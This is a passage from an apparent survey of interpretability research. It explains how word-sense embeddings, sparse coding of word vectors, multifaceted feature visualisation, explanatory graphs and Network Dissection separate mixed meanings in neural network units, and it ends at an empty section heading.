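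Somebody still had to choose the number ten. Bartunov, Osokin and colleagues (2015), in *Breaking Sticks and Ambiguities with Adaptive Skip-gram*, replaced it with a Dirichlet process, a probability model that allows an unlimited number of senses but expects few of them to matter. One can picture it as breaking a stick of length one. The first sense gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on:

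πₖ = βₖ (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₖ₋₁)

If the fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the first three senses have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose average is 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.1, the first sense has an average share of 91 percent before training. The expected number of senses grows with α times the logarithm of the number of times the word occurs, so frequent words tend to get more senses. All the neighbours in one context share a single hidden sense, whereas in Tian and colleagues' formula each neighbour has its own.

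The text now determines the number of senses for each word, but α strongly affects it. Bartunov and colleagues use the term "semantic resolution" for how many senses the model learns. At α = 0.05, "light" had one sense. At 0.075 it had two, one for brightness and one for military uses such as light tanks. At 0.1 it had six, including separate ones for light troops and, judging by the nearest words, light rail. Above 0.1, some senses became too specific or duplicated one another.

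They then tested how closely each model's grouping of sentences by sense matched reference labels, using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance-level grouping and 1 for a perfect match. On a data set they made from Wikipedia, their Dirichlet process model scored 0.286. Neelakantan and colleagues' three-sense version scored 0.194, and their threshold version at most 0.163. A three-sense version of Tian and colleagues' model scored 0.160. On three older data sets with labels from dictionaries and similar sources, no model scored above 0.1. The Dirichlet process was the best of these methods at finding senses, but none of them produced groupings close to those based on lexicographers' senses.

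A different kind of mixture model makes each word a set of regions in the vector space. In Athiwaratkun and Wilson's *Multimodal Word Distributions* (2017), the density for a word w is

f(x) = Σₖ pₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with its centre at μₖ, and the covariance matrix Σₖ gives its spread. One Gaussian for "rock" should be near "stone" and another near "jazz". Training increases the similarity between the distributions of words that occur near each other. *Gaussian Mixture Embeddings for Multiple Word Prototypes* (2015) had already combined Gaussian mixtures with skip-gram.

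### Whether sense vectors helped in practice

Most of these studies measured success by similarity ratings. Li and Jurafsky tested whether separate senses helped with practical tasks in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (2015). They built sense vectors, also with a Dirichlet process, and compared them with single vectors of the same length. This control matters because a program that receives a sense vector alongside the ordinary one has twice as many numbers to work with.

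Sense vectors raised the accuracy of labelling parts of speech from 0.925 to 0.938 with 50-number vectors, and from 0.940 to 0.952 with 100-number vectors. They also helped to identify relations between words and to judge how related two sentences were. They did not help to detect positive or negative opinions, and the gain in recognising names (0.852 to 0.854) was not statistically significant.

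Li and Jurafsky also tried giving each word a single vector of 300 numbers. These vectors reached 0.954 for parts of speech and 0.882 for names, better than any of the sense vectors. They concluded that the most straightforward way to improve results was with longer vectors. Some of the gains from sense vectors also disappeared in an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and can learn what to keep and discard. Perhaps the ordinary vectors already contained the senses, and a good enough network could use the sentence to pick out the right one.

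### A word vector as a weighted sum of senses

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) directly tested whether a word's vector contains its senses. They chose two random words and treated every occurrence of either as a single invented word. They computed a vector for the invented word while keeping the vectors of all other words fixed. They could then compare the new vector with the known vectors of the two original words.

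The new vector was almost exactly a weighted sum of the old ones, v ≈ αv₁ + βv₂. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the plane through v₁ and v₂ averaged 0.97, where 1 would mean it lay in the plane. The more frequent word's weight was close to 1. The rarer word's weight fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' frequencies.

The logarithm matters for rare senses. In a plain average, a sense that is 100 times rarer than the main one would have a weight of about 0.01 and would be lost in the noise. Arora and colleagues traced the slower decline to the way programs compute word vectors, which is to fit the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If r is the frequency of the rarer word divided by that of the commoner one, merging the two words reduces this logarithm by log(1 + r) for neighbours of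 the commoner word and by log(1 + 1/r) for neighbours of the rarer word. Their derivation gives

v ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + r)) v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + 1/r)) v₂

with two small constants c₁ and c₂. If both were 0.1, a sense 100 times rarer than the main one would still have a weight of 0.54. The derivation assumes that the two words are unrelated and share no neighbours, which is less plausible for related senses of a real word. The final version of the paper, from 2018, has a different theorem, in which the weight of each sense is its share of the word's occurrences, f₁/(f₁ + f₂) for the first. That formula gives rare senses no extra weight, so the evidence for their survival comes more from the experiment than from the theory.

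### Finding the senses with shared atoms

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by splitting all the words at once. They looked for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that each of about 60,000 word vectors was close to a weighted sum of at most five atoms. This is dictionary learning, which they call sparse coding. They used about 2,000 atoms, far more than the 300 dimensions of the word vectors. The algorithm, k-SVD, starts with randomly chosen word vectors as atoms, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the atoms.

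Arora and colleagues expected the atoms to correspond to senses because of their model of language, in which a writer drifts slowly from topic to topic. Each topic, or "discourse", is a direction c, and a word with vector v appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v), so a word is likely in a discourse if its vector points in a similar direction. Each sense of "tie" should belong to a discourse in which the word is common, and there should be far fewer discourses than words. They called the results "atoms of discourse". One can interpret an atom by listing the words nearest to it.

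| Word | Nearest words to each of its five atoms |
|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse; season, teams; scoreline, goalless; wires, cables; operatic, soprano |
| spring | beginning, months; dampers, brakes; flower, flowers; creek, brook; humid, winters |
| bank | bank, hsbc; believe, own; river, tributaries; masjid, chowk; hermetic, occult |

The atoms for "spring" match its senses well. "Tie" has two atoms for sport and one, wrongly, for opera. Only two of the five atoms for "bank" match familiar senses. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two are often mistakes.

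They also checked whether the atoms depended on the random start. Across five runs, about two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others. They merged the runs, removed unstable atoms, and then removed about 10 percent of the rest as meaningless, such as one for the surnames of people called Albert. Applying the same method to the atoms gave about 200 broader topics. The atom for biochemistry, for example, was roughly a sum of biology and chemistry.

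To measure how well the method found senses, the researchers designed a test like a police line-up, using 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. Each sense was represented by eight related words. For each ambiguous word, the program was given 20 senses, including the true ones and others taken from different words. When it picked four, 63 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 70 percent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. In a comparison where the program picked three senses, both figures were 23 points lower with vectors from non-negative sparse embedding, an older method that factorises word co-occurrence statistics. However, the program's score for each sense also included how close the eight words were to the ambiguous word's own undivided vector, so the result overstates what the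 atoms achieved alone.

Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors before Arora and colleagues did. Their *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) turned ordinary vectors into longer ones with few non-zero entries, using a penalty on the total size of the entries instead of a fixed limit, such as five, on the number of non-zero entries. *Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) describes a second version of the method that also sets negative entries to zero. Faruqui and colleagues wanted vectors that worked better in other tasks, and did not use them to separate senses.

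Subramanian and colleagues' *SPINE* (2017) used a sparse autoencoder for a similar purpose. The network learned to rebuild word vectors from noisy copies. According to *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), SPINE's training objective adds two terms to the reconstruction error to make the new vectors sparse and readable. Subramanian and colleagues tested readability with an intrusion task, in which people try to spot the word that doesn't belong among several that score high on one dimension. They report that people found SPINE's dimensions more interpretable than those of earlier methods. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models.

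### Contexts or vectors, senses or atoms

| Method | What it works from | What the researchers set |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Every context of a word | Ten senses per word |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | Every context of a word | Three senses, or a distance threshold |
| Tian and colleagues | Every context of a word | Ten senses per word |
| Bartunov and colleagues | Every context of a word | α, which controls the number of senses |
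| Arora and colleagues | Finished word vectors | About 2,000 atoms, at most five per word |

The first four methods need the original text, but they can identify which sense a word has in a particular sentence. They assume that a word has one sense at a time, which is reasonable because "bank" rarely has two meanings at once. Finding the atoms requires only the finished vectors. The atoms show which senses a word has, but matching those senses to sentences takes a separate step.

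Clustering also handles each word separately, so the senses of one word cannot influence those of another. Reisinger and Mooney saw this as a drawback, because sharing information between words would have helped with rare ones. With shared atoms, "tie" and "waistcoat" can both use the clothing atom, so evidence about one word helps define a sense of the other.

Dictionary learning still required choosing a number of senses. The words in the line-up test had between two and 14 senses in WordNet, but every word got at most five atoms. A word with two senses could get false ones, while five atoms were too few to cover every sense of a word with 14. Arora and colleagues suggested showing a person the 20 nearest atoms instead, since people are better at recognising a sense than at listing all of them.

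The sums in word vectors also arise differently from those in a network's layer. When a photograph shows a cat on a car, the two features add up because both are present in one input, whereas the senses of "tie" add up because training combined thousands of sentences, most of which used only one sense. Arora and colleagues' result therefore shows that sparse coding can separate meanings that share a vector, but not that a network's response to a single input is the same kind of sum.

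## 2015 to 2019: clustering images and modelling mixtures of parts in vision networks

Researchers could describe a sense of "tie" by listing the words nearest to it, but they needed pictures to describe what excites a unit in an image classifier. They could search a collection for the photographs that activated the unit most, or make a new picture by activation maximisation, the basic form of feature visualisation. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups tried to produce multiple pictures for a unit, each showing one of the things it responds to. Others divided up the unit's response within each photograph, or grouped the activations of a whole layer.

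### How one picture can mix several facets

Activation maximisation starts from a random image. A program calculates how a small change in the colour of each pixel would change the unit's activation, alters every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. With no other constraint the result is usually unrecognisable, so researchers also penalise unnatural images. Nguyen and colleagues write the goal as finding the image

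x* = argmaxₓ (a(x) − R(x))

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x and R(x) is the penalty, for instance for large differences between neighbouring pixels.

This formula doesn't favour images that show a single facet. Suppose a red pepper in either half of the image adds 3 to the "bell pepper" unit's activation, and so does a green one. A picture with one red and one green pepper then scores 6, the same as a picture with two red ones. Different areas of the image can therefore drift towards different facets, which is how Nguyen and colleagues explain the odd mixtures of colours and fragments in earlier pictures. Trying several random starts doesn't help much, since they usually lead to the same picture, as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009.

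The starting image can steer the optimization toward one facet instead of a blend, and Nguyen and colleagues' method relies on this. They took pairs of photographs that showed different facets, such as ostrich heads against a blue sky and distant ostriches on a plain, and averaged each pair in various proportions. Optimization from these averages usually produced one facet rather than a hybrid.

### Clustering the images of a class

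In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) wanted separate pictures of the different "styles" within a class such as "orange" or "pool table". In their network, the output for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer. If "orange" is the top class for two images, it is also the top class for any sum of their activation vectors with positive weights, because it scores higher than every other class in both parts of the sum. The vectors for "orange" therefore fill one continuous cone, and the class output doesn't show the boundaries between styles.

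Wei and colleagues found the styles by clustering the vectors themselves. They mention non-negative factorisation but say little else about how they did this. For each cluster, they made a mask that records which units are active. If a cluster uses units 1 and 3 but not unit 2, its mask is (1, 0, 1). They then ran activation maximisation for the class with the inactive units, here unit 2, switched off so that they had no influence on the pixels.

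The pictures for different clusters varied in scale, viewing angle, colour, condition and content. Masks could also restrict the picture by position. For "terrier" the network had learned dog heads in every position, but for "monastery" it had learned domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

Wei and colleagues judged all this by eye. Their only table of numbers measures how well they could rebuild a photograph from its activations, which is a different task. In another experiment, masks chosen at random also produced different styles, and the choice of mask mattered more than the random start. Different-looking pictures are therefore not good evidence that the clusters behind them are the right ones.

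### One picture per facet

Nguyen and colleagues' method works for hidden units as well as output units. It has six steps.

1. Collect images that excite the unit. For an output unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a hidden unit, they are the 1,000 images with the highest activations out of 50,000.
2. Record the activations of a whole layer for each image. In the fully connected layers near the end of the network, this gives 4,096 numbers.
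3. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a technique that draws a map with similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre, pixel by pixel, to get one blurry image.
6. Run activation maximisation for the unit, starting from the blurry image.

The method worked well for output units. The "movie theater" unit gave pictures of rows of seats and of the facade by day and by night, and the "convertible" unit gave cars of different colours from the front and the back. The colours were more natural than in earlier pictures, though Nguyen and colleagues call this a subjective judgement. They picked many of the examples by hand, but for one comparison with earlier methods they used the classes from the older papers.

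Some clusters did not produce their own facet. For example, a cluster of stuffed peppers produced a picture of peppers without the stuffing. Perhaps the unit does not respond to stuffing, or perhaps whole peppers are so common that the process tends to produce them instead.

Hidden units were harder to split. In the first two layers the facets of a unit looked alike, and from the third layer onwards they differed more and more. In the fully connected hidden layers, many units seemed to be mixtures. One unit's picture looked like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle, and its 15 strongest images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Those all fit the label "something underwater", but the clusters among its top 1,000 images also included bells, human faces and trucks. Whichever cluster the process started from, it produced much the same picture, a turtle with goggles.

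To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues used a technique that highlights the pixels responsible for a unit's activation. In the turtles, bells, heads and car wheels, it mostly highlighted round, goggle-like shapes. They concluded that the unit might be a mixture with one main facet, or part of a representation spread over many units. It could also be a detector of round, goggle-like shapes, in which case it has one meaning and the clusters are only facets. For another unit, the visualization method produced a yellow dog whether it started from photocopiers or trucks. The method worked best on output units, whose meaning people had fixed in advance, and often failed to separate the facets of the hidden units that seemed most mixed.

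### Varied pictures without clusters

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes a way of getting varied pictures that needs no photographs. The program makes several pictures at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For each picture it computes a table G, whose entry for two channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Here aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. This table, which comes from research on imitating artistic styles, records which channels are active together but not where. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables for all pairs of pictures. The program maximises this term together with the unit's activation.

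For example, in a layer with two channels, one picture might activate only channel 1, with a value of 2 at a single position. Its table then has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If a second picture shows the same thing in a different place, its table is identical, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the pair gets the full penalty. The program therefore can't satisfy the diversity term just by moving an object. If the second picture instead activates only channel 2, the similarity is 0 and there is no penalty.

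One unit shows how varied pictures can correct a wrong interpretation. Its single picture had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. But some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to respond to fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then checked this against photographs that excite the unit. Most fitted the new interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. This check went further than most in this period because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

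The term that pushes the pictures to differ can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, one might want separate pictures of a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball, but the term doesn't guarantee this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that methods based on photographs, like Wei and colleagues', could separate facets more naturally but might be less helpful for predicting how a network behaves on different data.

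For another unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. This is the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 that *Zoom In* later made well known. *Feature Visualization* treated such units as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right parts to study, and turned to directions in activation space. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than individual neurons did. The researchers said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

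### The explanatory graph

A convolutional filter's activation map can have several peaks. In a network trained to recognise horses, one filter may peak at both the head and the neck of the same horse. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, tried to separate such peaks without part labels. They use the term "part pattern" for a peak that marks a part of the object, and treat the other peaks as noise.

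They distinguish peaks that mark parts from noise by checking what the layer above detects around them. If a peak marks a horse's ear, filters in that layer should mark nearby parts, such as the head, at about the usual distance. A peak without such parts around it is probably noise.

The model treats a filter's map as a cloud of points, with more points where the activation is higher. Each point comes from one of the filter's N part patterns or from a source of noise. The probability of the whole map is

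P(map) = Πₓ [Σᵥ P(V) P(pₓ | V)]^F(x)

The product runs over all positions x in the map. F(x) is the activation there, with negative values set to zero, and pₓ is the location in the image. The sum runs over the N patterns and the noise source, which all have the same prior probability, P(V) = 1/(N + 1). For noise, P(pₓ | V) is the same everywhere. For a part pattern V, it is

P(pₓ | V) = γ Πᵤ N(pₓ; μᵥ − μᵤ + pᵤ, σᵤ²)^(1/M)

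Here u runs over M patterns in the layer above that are linked to V. The usual positions of V and u are μᵥ and μᵤ, and pᵤ is the position of u in this image. N(…) is a bell curve with variance σᵤ², and γ is a scaling constant. The formula combines the linked patterns' predictions of where V should be.

For example, considering only horizontal positions, the ear might usually be at 30, the head at 40 and the neck at 60. In one photograph the horse stands further to the right, with its head at 50 and its neck at 72. The head's position implies an ear at 30 − 40 + 50 = 40, and the neck's position implies one at 30 − 60 + 72 = 42. If both bell curves have the same width, the ear pattern is centred on 41. A peak at 42 probably belongs to the ear pattern, while a peak at 90 is probably noise.

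The program fits the model from the top layer down.

1. In the top layer, which has no layer above it, give each pattern only a usual position in the image.
2. In each layer, start with random usual positions. For every active point in every training image, calculate the probability that each pattern produced it.
3. Move each pattern's usual position towards the points it probably produced, using μᵥ ← μᵥ + η Σ P(V | pₓ) F(x) ∂log P(pₓ, V)/∂μᵥ, where η is a small step size and the sum runs over all points and images.
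4. Below the top layer, choose the 15 patterns in the layer above that best predict the pattern's position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds. Then place each pattern in each image at the point where F(x) P(pₓ | V) is highest, and use these positions to fit the layer below.

This procedure is expectation-maximisation, which Tian and colleagues also used in their model of word senses. It produces a graph whose nodes are patterns, with links between patterns in neighbouring layers. Zhang and colleagues used four of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16, an image classifier, and gave every filter either 20 or 40 patterns.

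They tested whether each pattern stays on the same part by measuring how much its distance from a bird's head, back and tail varies between photographs. As a share of the image's diagonal, the variation was 0.064 for patterns from VGG-16 and 0.140 for whole filters. In a 50-layer network it was 0.085 and 0.133. This measure favours the method, though, because the model already selects peaks at steady distances from other patterns. Human raters also judged the strongest detections, and found that a pattern's showed the same part more often than a filter's.

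The more practical test was to find an animal's head from only three labelled examples of each kind of animal. Zhang and colleagues linked the patterns to the label with an And-Or graph, a tree in which some nodes list alternatives and others list components. The program selected patterns near each labelled head and used their positions to find heads in new photographs. The table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, so lower is better.

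| Photographs | Explanatory graph | Best competing method | The group's version that used part labels to find patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Six kinds of animal | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| Thirty kinds of animal | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, added a stricter test, in which the predicted and true boxes had to overlap by at least half of the total area they covered. The explanatory graph succeeded in 39 percent of cases for the thirty animals and 20 percent for the six, compared with 32 and 16 percent for the best competitor, a standard object detector. For cows, however, the graph succeeded in 8 percent of cases and the detector in 19 percent.

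Patterns found without labels were therefore about as useful as patterns found with labels. It is less clear how much splitting the filters contributed to the lead over competing methods, because none of those methods combined undivided filters with the same And-Or graph.

The model also dealt with a narrow kind of mixing. Zhang and colleagues tuned each network to one category of animal and fitted a separate graph to it, so each graph separated parts of one kind of animal, such as a horse's head and neck, rather than unrelated objects such as cats and cars. The graph distinguishes a filter's patterns only by their positions, so it could treat two different things as one pattern if they appear in the same place relative to their surroundings. The researchers call the graph a rough representation and say that textures remain hard to separate.

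### Training filters to hold one part

The same group also tried to prevent mixing during training. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) trained a network to classify images correctly and added a second objective that rewards each filter for responding to one part of one category.

The objective compares a filter's map, an n × n grid, with a set of templates. There is a positive template for every position μ in the grid, with the value

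tᵢⱼ = τ max(1 − βd/n, −1)

at a point d steps away from μ. With n = 8 and the β of 4 that they used, the values are τ at the centre, τ/2 one step away, zero at two steps, −τ/2 at three and −τ from there on. A map with a single peak fits one of these templates well, but activations far from the peak reduce the fit. There is also a negative template, with −τ everywhere, which fits a silent filter best. The fit between a map x and a template T is

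p(x | T) = exp(Σ xᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ) / Z

where Z makes the values for all training images add up to 1. The filter's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x | T) log(p(x | T) / p(x))

The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly matches one template. The method assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, then trains it towards a single activation peak on images of that category and no activation on all others. A separate "mask layer" removes any activation far from the highest peak before the map passes to the next layer.

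Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a score adapted from Bau and colleagues' work on matching units to labelled concepts. The score is the probability that a filter's active region matches its best-fitting labelled part, averaged over filters. It rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16 networks that each recognised one of six animals.

Accuracy in those networks fell from 98.7 to 95.4 percent, so they made more than three times as many errors. But when one network had to distinguish all six animals, accuracy rose from 98.0 to 98.5 percent, or from 89.7 to 91.6 percent with a different training loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier.

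A longer version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, shows that the mask produced part of the improvement. In the top layer of VGG-16, the filters' positions varied by 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.094 with only the mask, and 0.096 with both the mask and the loss. The loss did affect the maps before masking, raising the share of a filter's activation near the main peak from 37 to 57 percent, but the other 43 percent still lay elsewhere.

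The longer version also lists drawbacks. The method assumes one object per image and doesn't suit textures or the lower layers, which mostly represent textures. Smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the new networks. Because each filter belongs to one category, a network with many categories has few filters for each. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its top layer, or about 17 for each of 30 animals, but a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object would have only about one filter for every two kinds. The good accuracy with six or thirty animals is therefore weak evidence that a network can do without mixed units. The rule also prevents useful sharing, such as one filter for the heads of both cats and dogs. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left filters for shared parts to future work.

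### Grouping the activations of a whole layer

Other researchers grouped a layer's activation vectors instead of dividing single units. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, applies non-negative factorisation to the activation vectors of a single image, one for each position, and describes them as sums of a few groups of neurons. A position can belong to several groups at once, which k-means doesn't allow. But the method computes new groups for every image, so a group from one photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next.

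*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a single map made from a million images. The method runs each image through InceptionV1 and keeps the activation vector from one random position. It arranges these vectors on a plane with UMAP, a technique similar to t-SNE, then lays a grid over the plane and averages the vectors in each cell. It makes a picture for each average by a form of activation maximisation, and labels each cell with the class that its activations support most. Support is measured by a form of contribution, the activation multiplied by the rate at which the class's output rises with it.

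The atlas for a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, water, written text, people and fruit. It also shows which cells support a given class. In this layer, cells that show windows, cranes and water support "fireboat", and the cell with windows supports "streetcar" even more. The atlas also led to a test of the network's behaviour and helped to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

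But you can't tell from an averaged cell whether it holds one feature or a sum of several. In a middle layer, sand and water have separate cells, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, a single cell shows both. The network may have formed a new sandbar feature, or the layer may contain the sand and water features added together, like the cat and the car in the toy layer. The atlas would look much the same in either case. It also shows only what occurs in the sampled images, and a path that is smooth on the flat map may not be smooth in the original space, which has hundreds of dimensions.

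Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). The method cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network, and groups the segments by their activations with k-means. It then removes outliers and estimates how much each group matters to the class. K-means puts each item in only one cluster, but because ACE clusters segments rather than whole photographs, a picture of a cat sitting on a car can yield one segment for the cat cluster and another for the car cluster. Segmenting doesn't separate features that occupy the same place, such as an object's colour and its shape.

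### Choosing and interpreting the groups

| Method | What determines the number of groups | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues' facets | A chosen number of clusters, usually ten | One picture per cluster |
| Diversity term | A chosen number of pictures | The pictures |
| Explanatory graph | A chosen number of patterns per filter | A score and a position for each pattern in each image |
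| Activation atlas | The size of the grid cells | A map of pictures |
| ACE | A chosen number of clusters | Groups of image segments, with scores |

In every case the researchers chose the number of groups or something that fixed it. K-means set to ten clusters returns ten whether a unit has two facets or thirty, and Nguyen and colleagues called finding the true number an important open question. The first question in the paper on explanatory graphs was how many patterns a filter holds, but researchers had to set that number before fitting the model. Bartunov and colleagues had already let the text influence the number of senses of a word, although their setting for α mattered a great deal. None of these vision methods let the data influence the number of groups in this way.

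The groups also didn't show whether a unit had one meaning or several. The diversity term produced pictures of different kinds of ball for one unit, and of cats, foxes and cars for another. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called the first a mostly coherent idea and the second a strange mixture. Most people would agree from looking at the pictures, but nothing the program computed distinguished the two units. The goggles unit shows how uncertain such judgements can be. Later researchers looked for better evidence in the circuits around a unit.

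Pictures are also hard to use in further experiments. Testing whether a unit's car facet affects the output requires a measure of how strongly the facet is present in each new image. A picture doesn't provide this measure, and neither does a standard t-SNE map, because new images can't be added to it. The explanatory graph does provide it, so Zhang and colleagues could use the graph to find heads in new photographs.

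## 2017 to 2023: Network Dissection and its variants

Researchers who made pictures for single units assumed that a unit is easier to interpret than an arbitrary mixture of units, though a 2013 result had already cast doubt on this. To test the assumption properly, researchers needed a score they could calculate for both units and mixtures. A group at MIT introduced one in 2017, based on images with labelled contents, and others then used it to describe mixed units in more detail.

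### Units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that activate a unit most with the images that score highest along a random direction. A direction gives each unit in the layer a weight, and an image's score is the weighted sum of its activations. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for the others. In the toy layer, where a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car (1, 1) and a dog (0, 1), the direction (0.6, −0.8) gives the cat a score of 0.6, the car −0.2 and the dog −0.8.

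In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the images that most activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for finding meaning, and that meaning seems to belong to the space of activations as a whole. If so, there is little point in splitting a mixed unit, because the choice of unit was arbitrary.

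However, they judged rows of images by eye, without a score, and each row contained only the few images at the extreme end of a direction. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the layer behaves on other inputs.

### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a score computed over a whole collection of images. They merged several labelled collections into one called Broden, which labels 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method applies five steps to each unit of a convolutional network.

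1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
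5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the images have 40,000 pixels in total, so the unit marks 200. Cats cover 1,000 pixels, and 110 of the marked pixels fall on them. The union is 200 + 1,000 − 110 = 1,090 pixels. The IoU is 110/1,090, or about 0.10, which is high enough for the unit to count as a cat detector.

The threshold keeps all the scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Even if all 200 marked pixels fell on cats, the IoU would be only 0.2. The project page by Bau and colleagues lists 0.293 for a "train" unit in ResNet-152 and 0.142 for a "house" unit. Changing the cut-off affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

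Dividing by the union penalises labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, another common measure, but only "pet" gets a perfect IoU.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether each label described most of a unit's 15 top image patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 71 percent of the automatic labels passed for units that people could interpret, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns those units detect.

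### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues could use this score to test the claim about random directions. Replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of detectors about the same if most directions are meaningful, but reduce it if training has aligned concepts with units.

Network Dissection used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A random rotation replaced each unit with a weighted sum of all 256, while preserving every distance and angle between activation vectors. For example, a layer with one unit for cats and one for dogs might give (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. Rotating by 45 degrees changes these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The two points are as far apart as before, but the second number is now the same for cats and dogs.

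Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one unit detects. Fully rotating the layer lowered the count by 80 percent. They also tried partial rotations and found that larger rotations lowered the count more.

The rotation does not reduce what the network can do. If the layer outputs f(x) and the rest of the network computes g, the original answer is g(f(x)). Rotating with a matrix Q changes the layer's output to Qf(x). Applying Qᵀ before g recovers f(x), since QᵀQf(x) = f(x), so the network gives the same answer.

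Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3 percent, then reset and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9 percent without rotation and 51.7 percent with it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects. Both networks lost detectors, and the places network, which had more to start with, lost more.

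In one Network Dissection example, the top images for a rotated direction looked like a consistent set of heads, but the direction's IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues may well have seen real patterns in their rows of images in 2013, but a pattern in the top few images is weak evidence about a direction. The rotation test shows that units match labelled concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that units are the best possible directions or that each unit responds to only one concept.

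Later work offers a reason units are special. Functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which singles out the units' axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that with activation functions that favour other directions, activations gathered around those directions instead. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that separately trained networks also have more similar axes than chance would predict. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that no single set of axes is necessary for a given accuracy.

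Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 units to 768. Accuracy hardly changed, but the layer detected many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. One would expect this result if units were mixed because 256 were too few for the concepts, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, but a wider layer also has more chances to match a label.

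### What the best label leaves out

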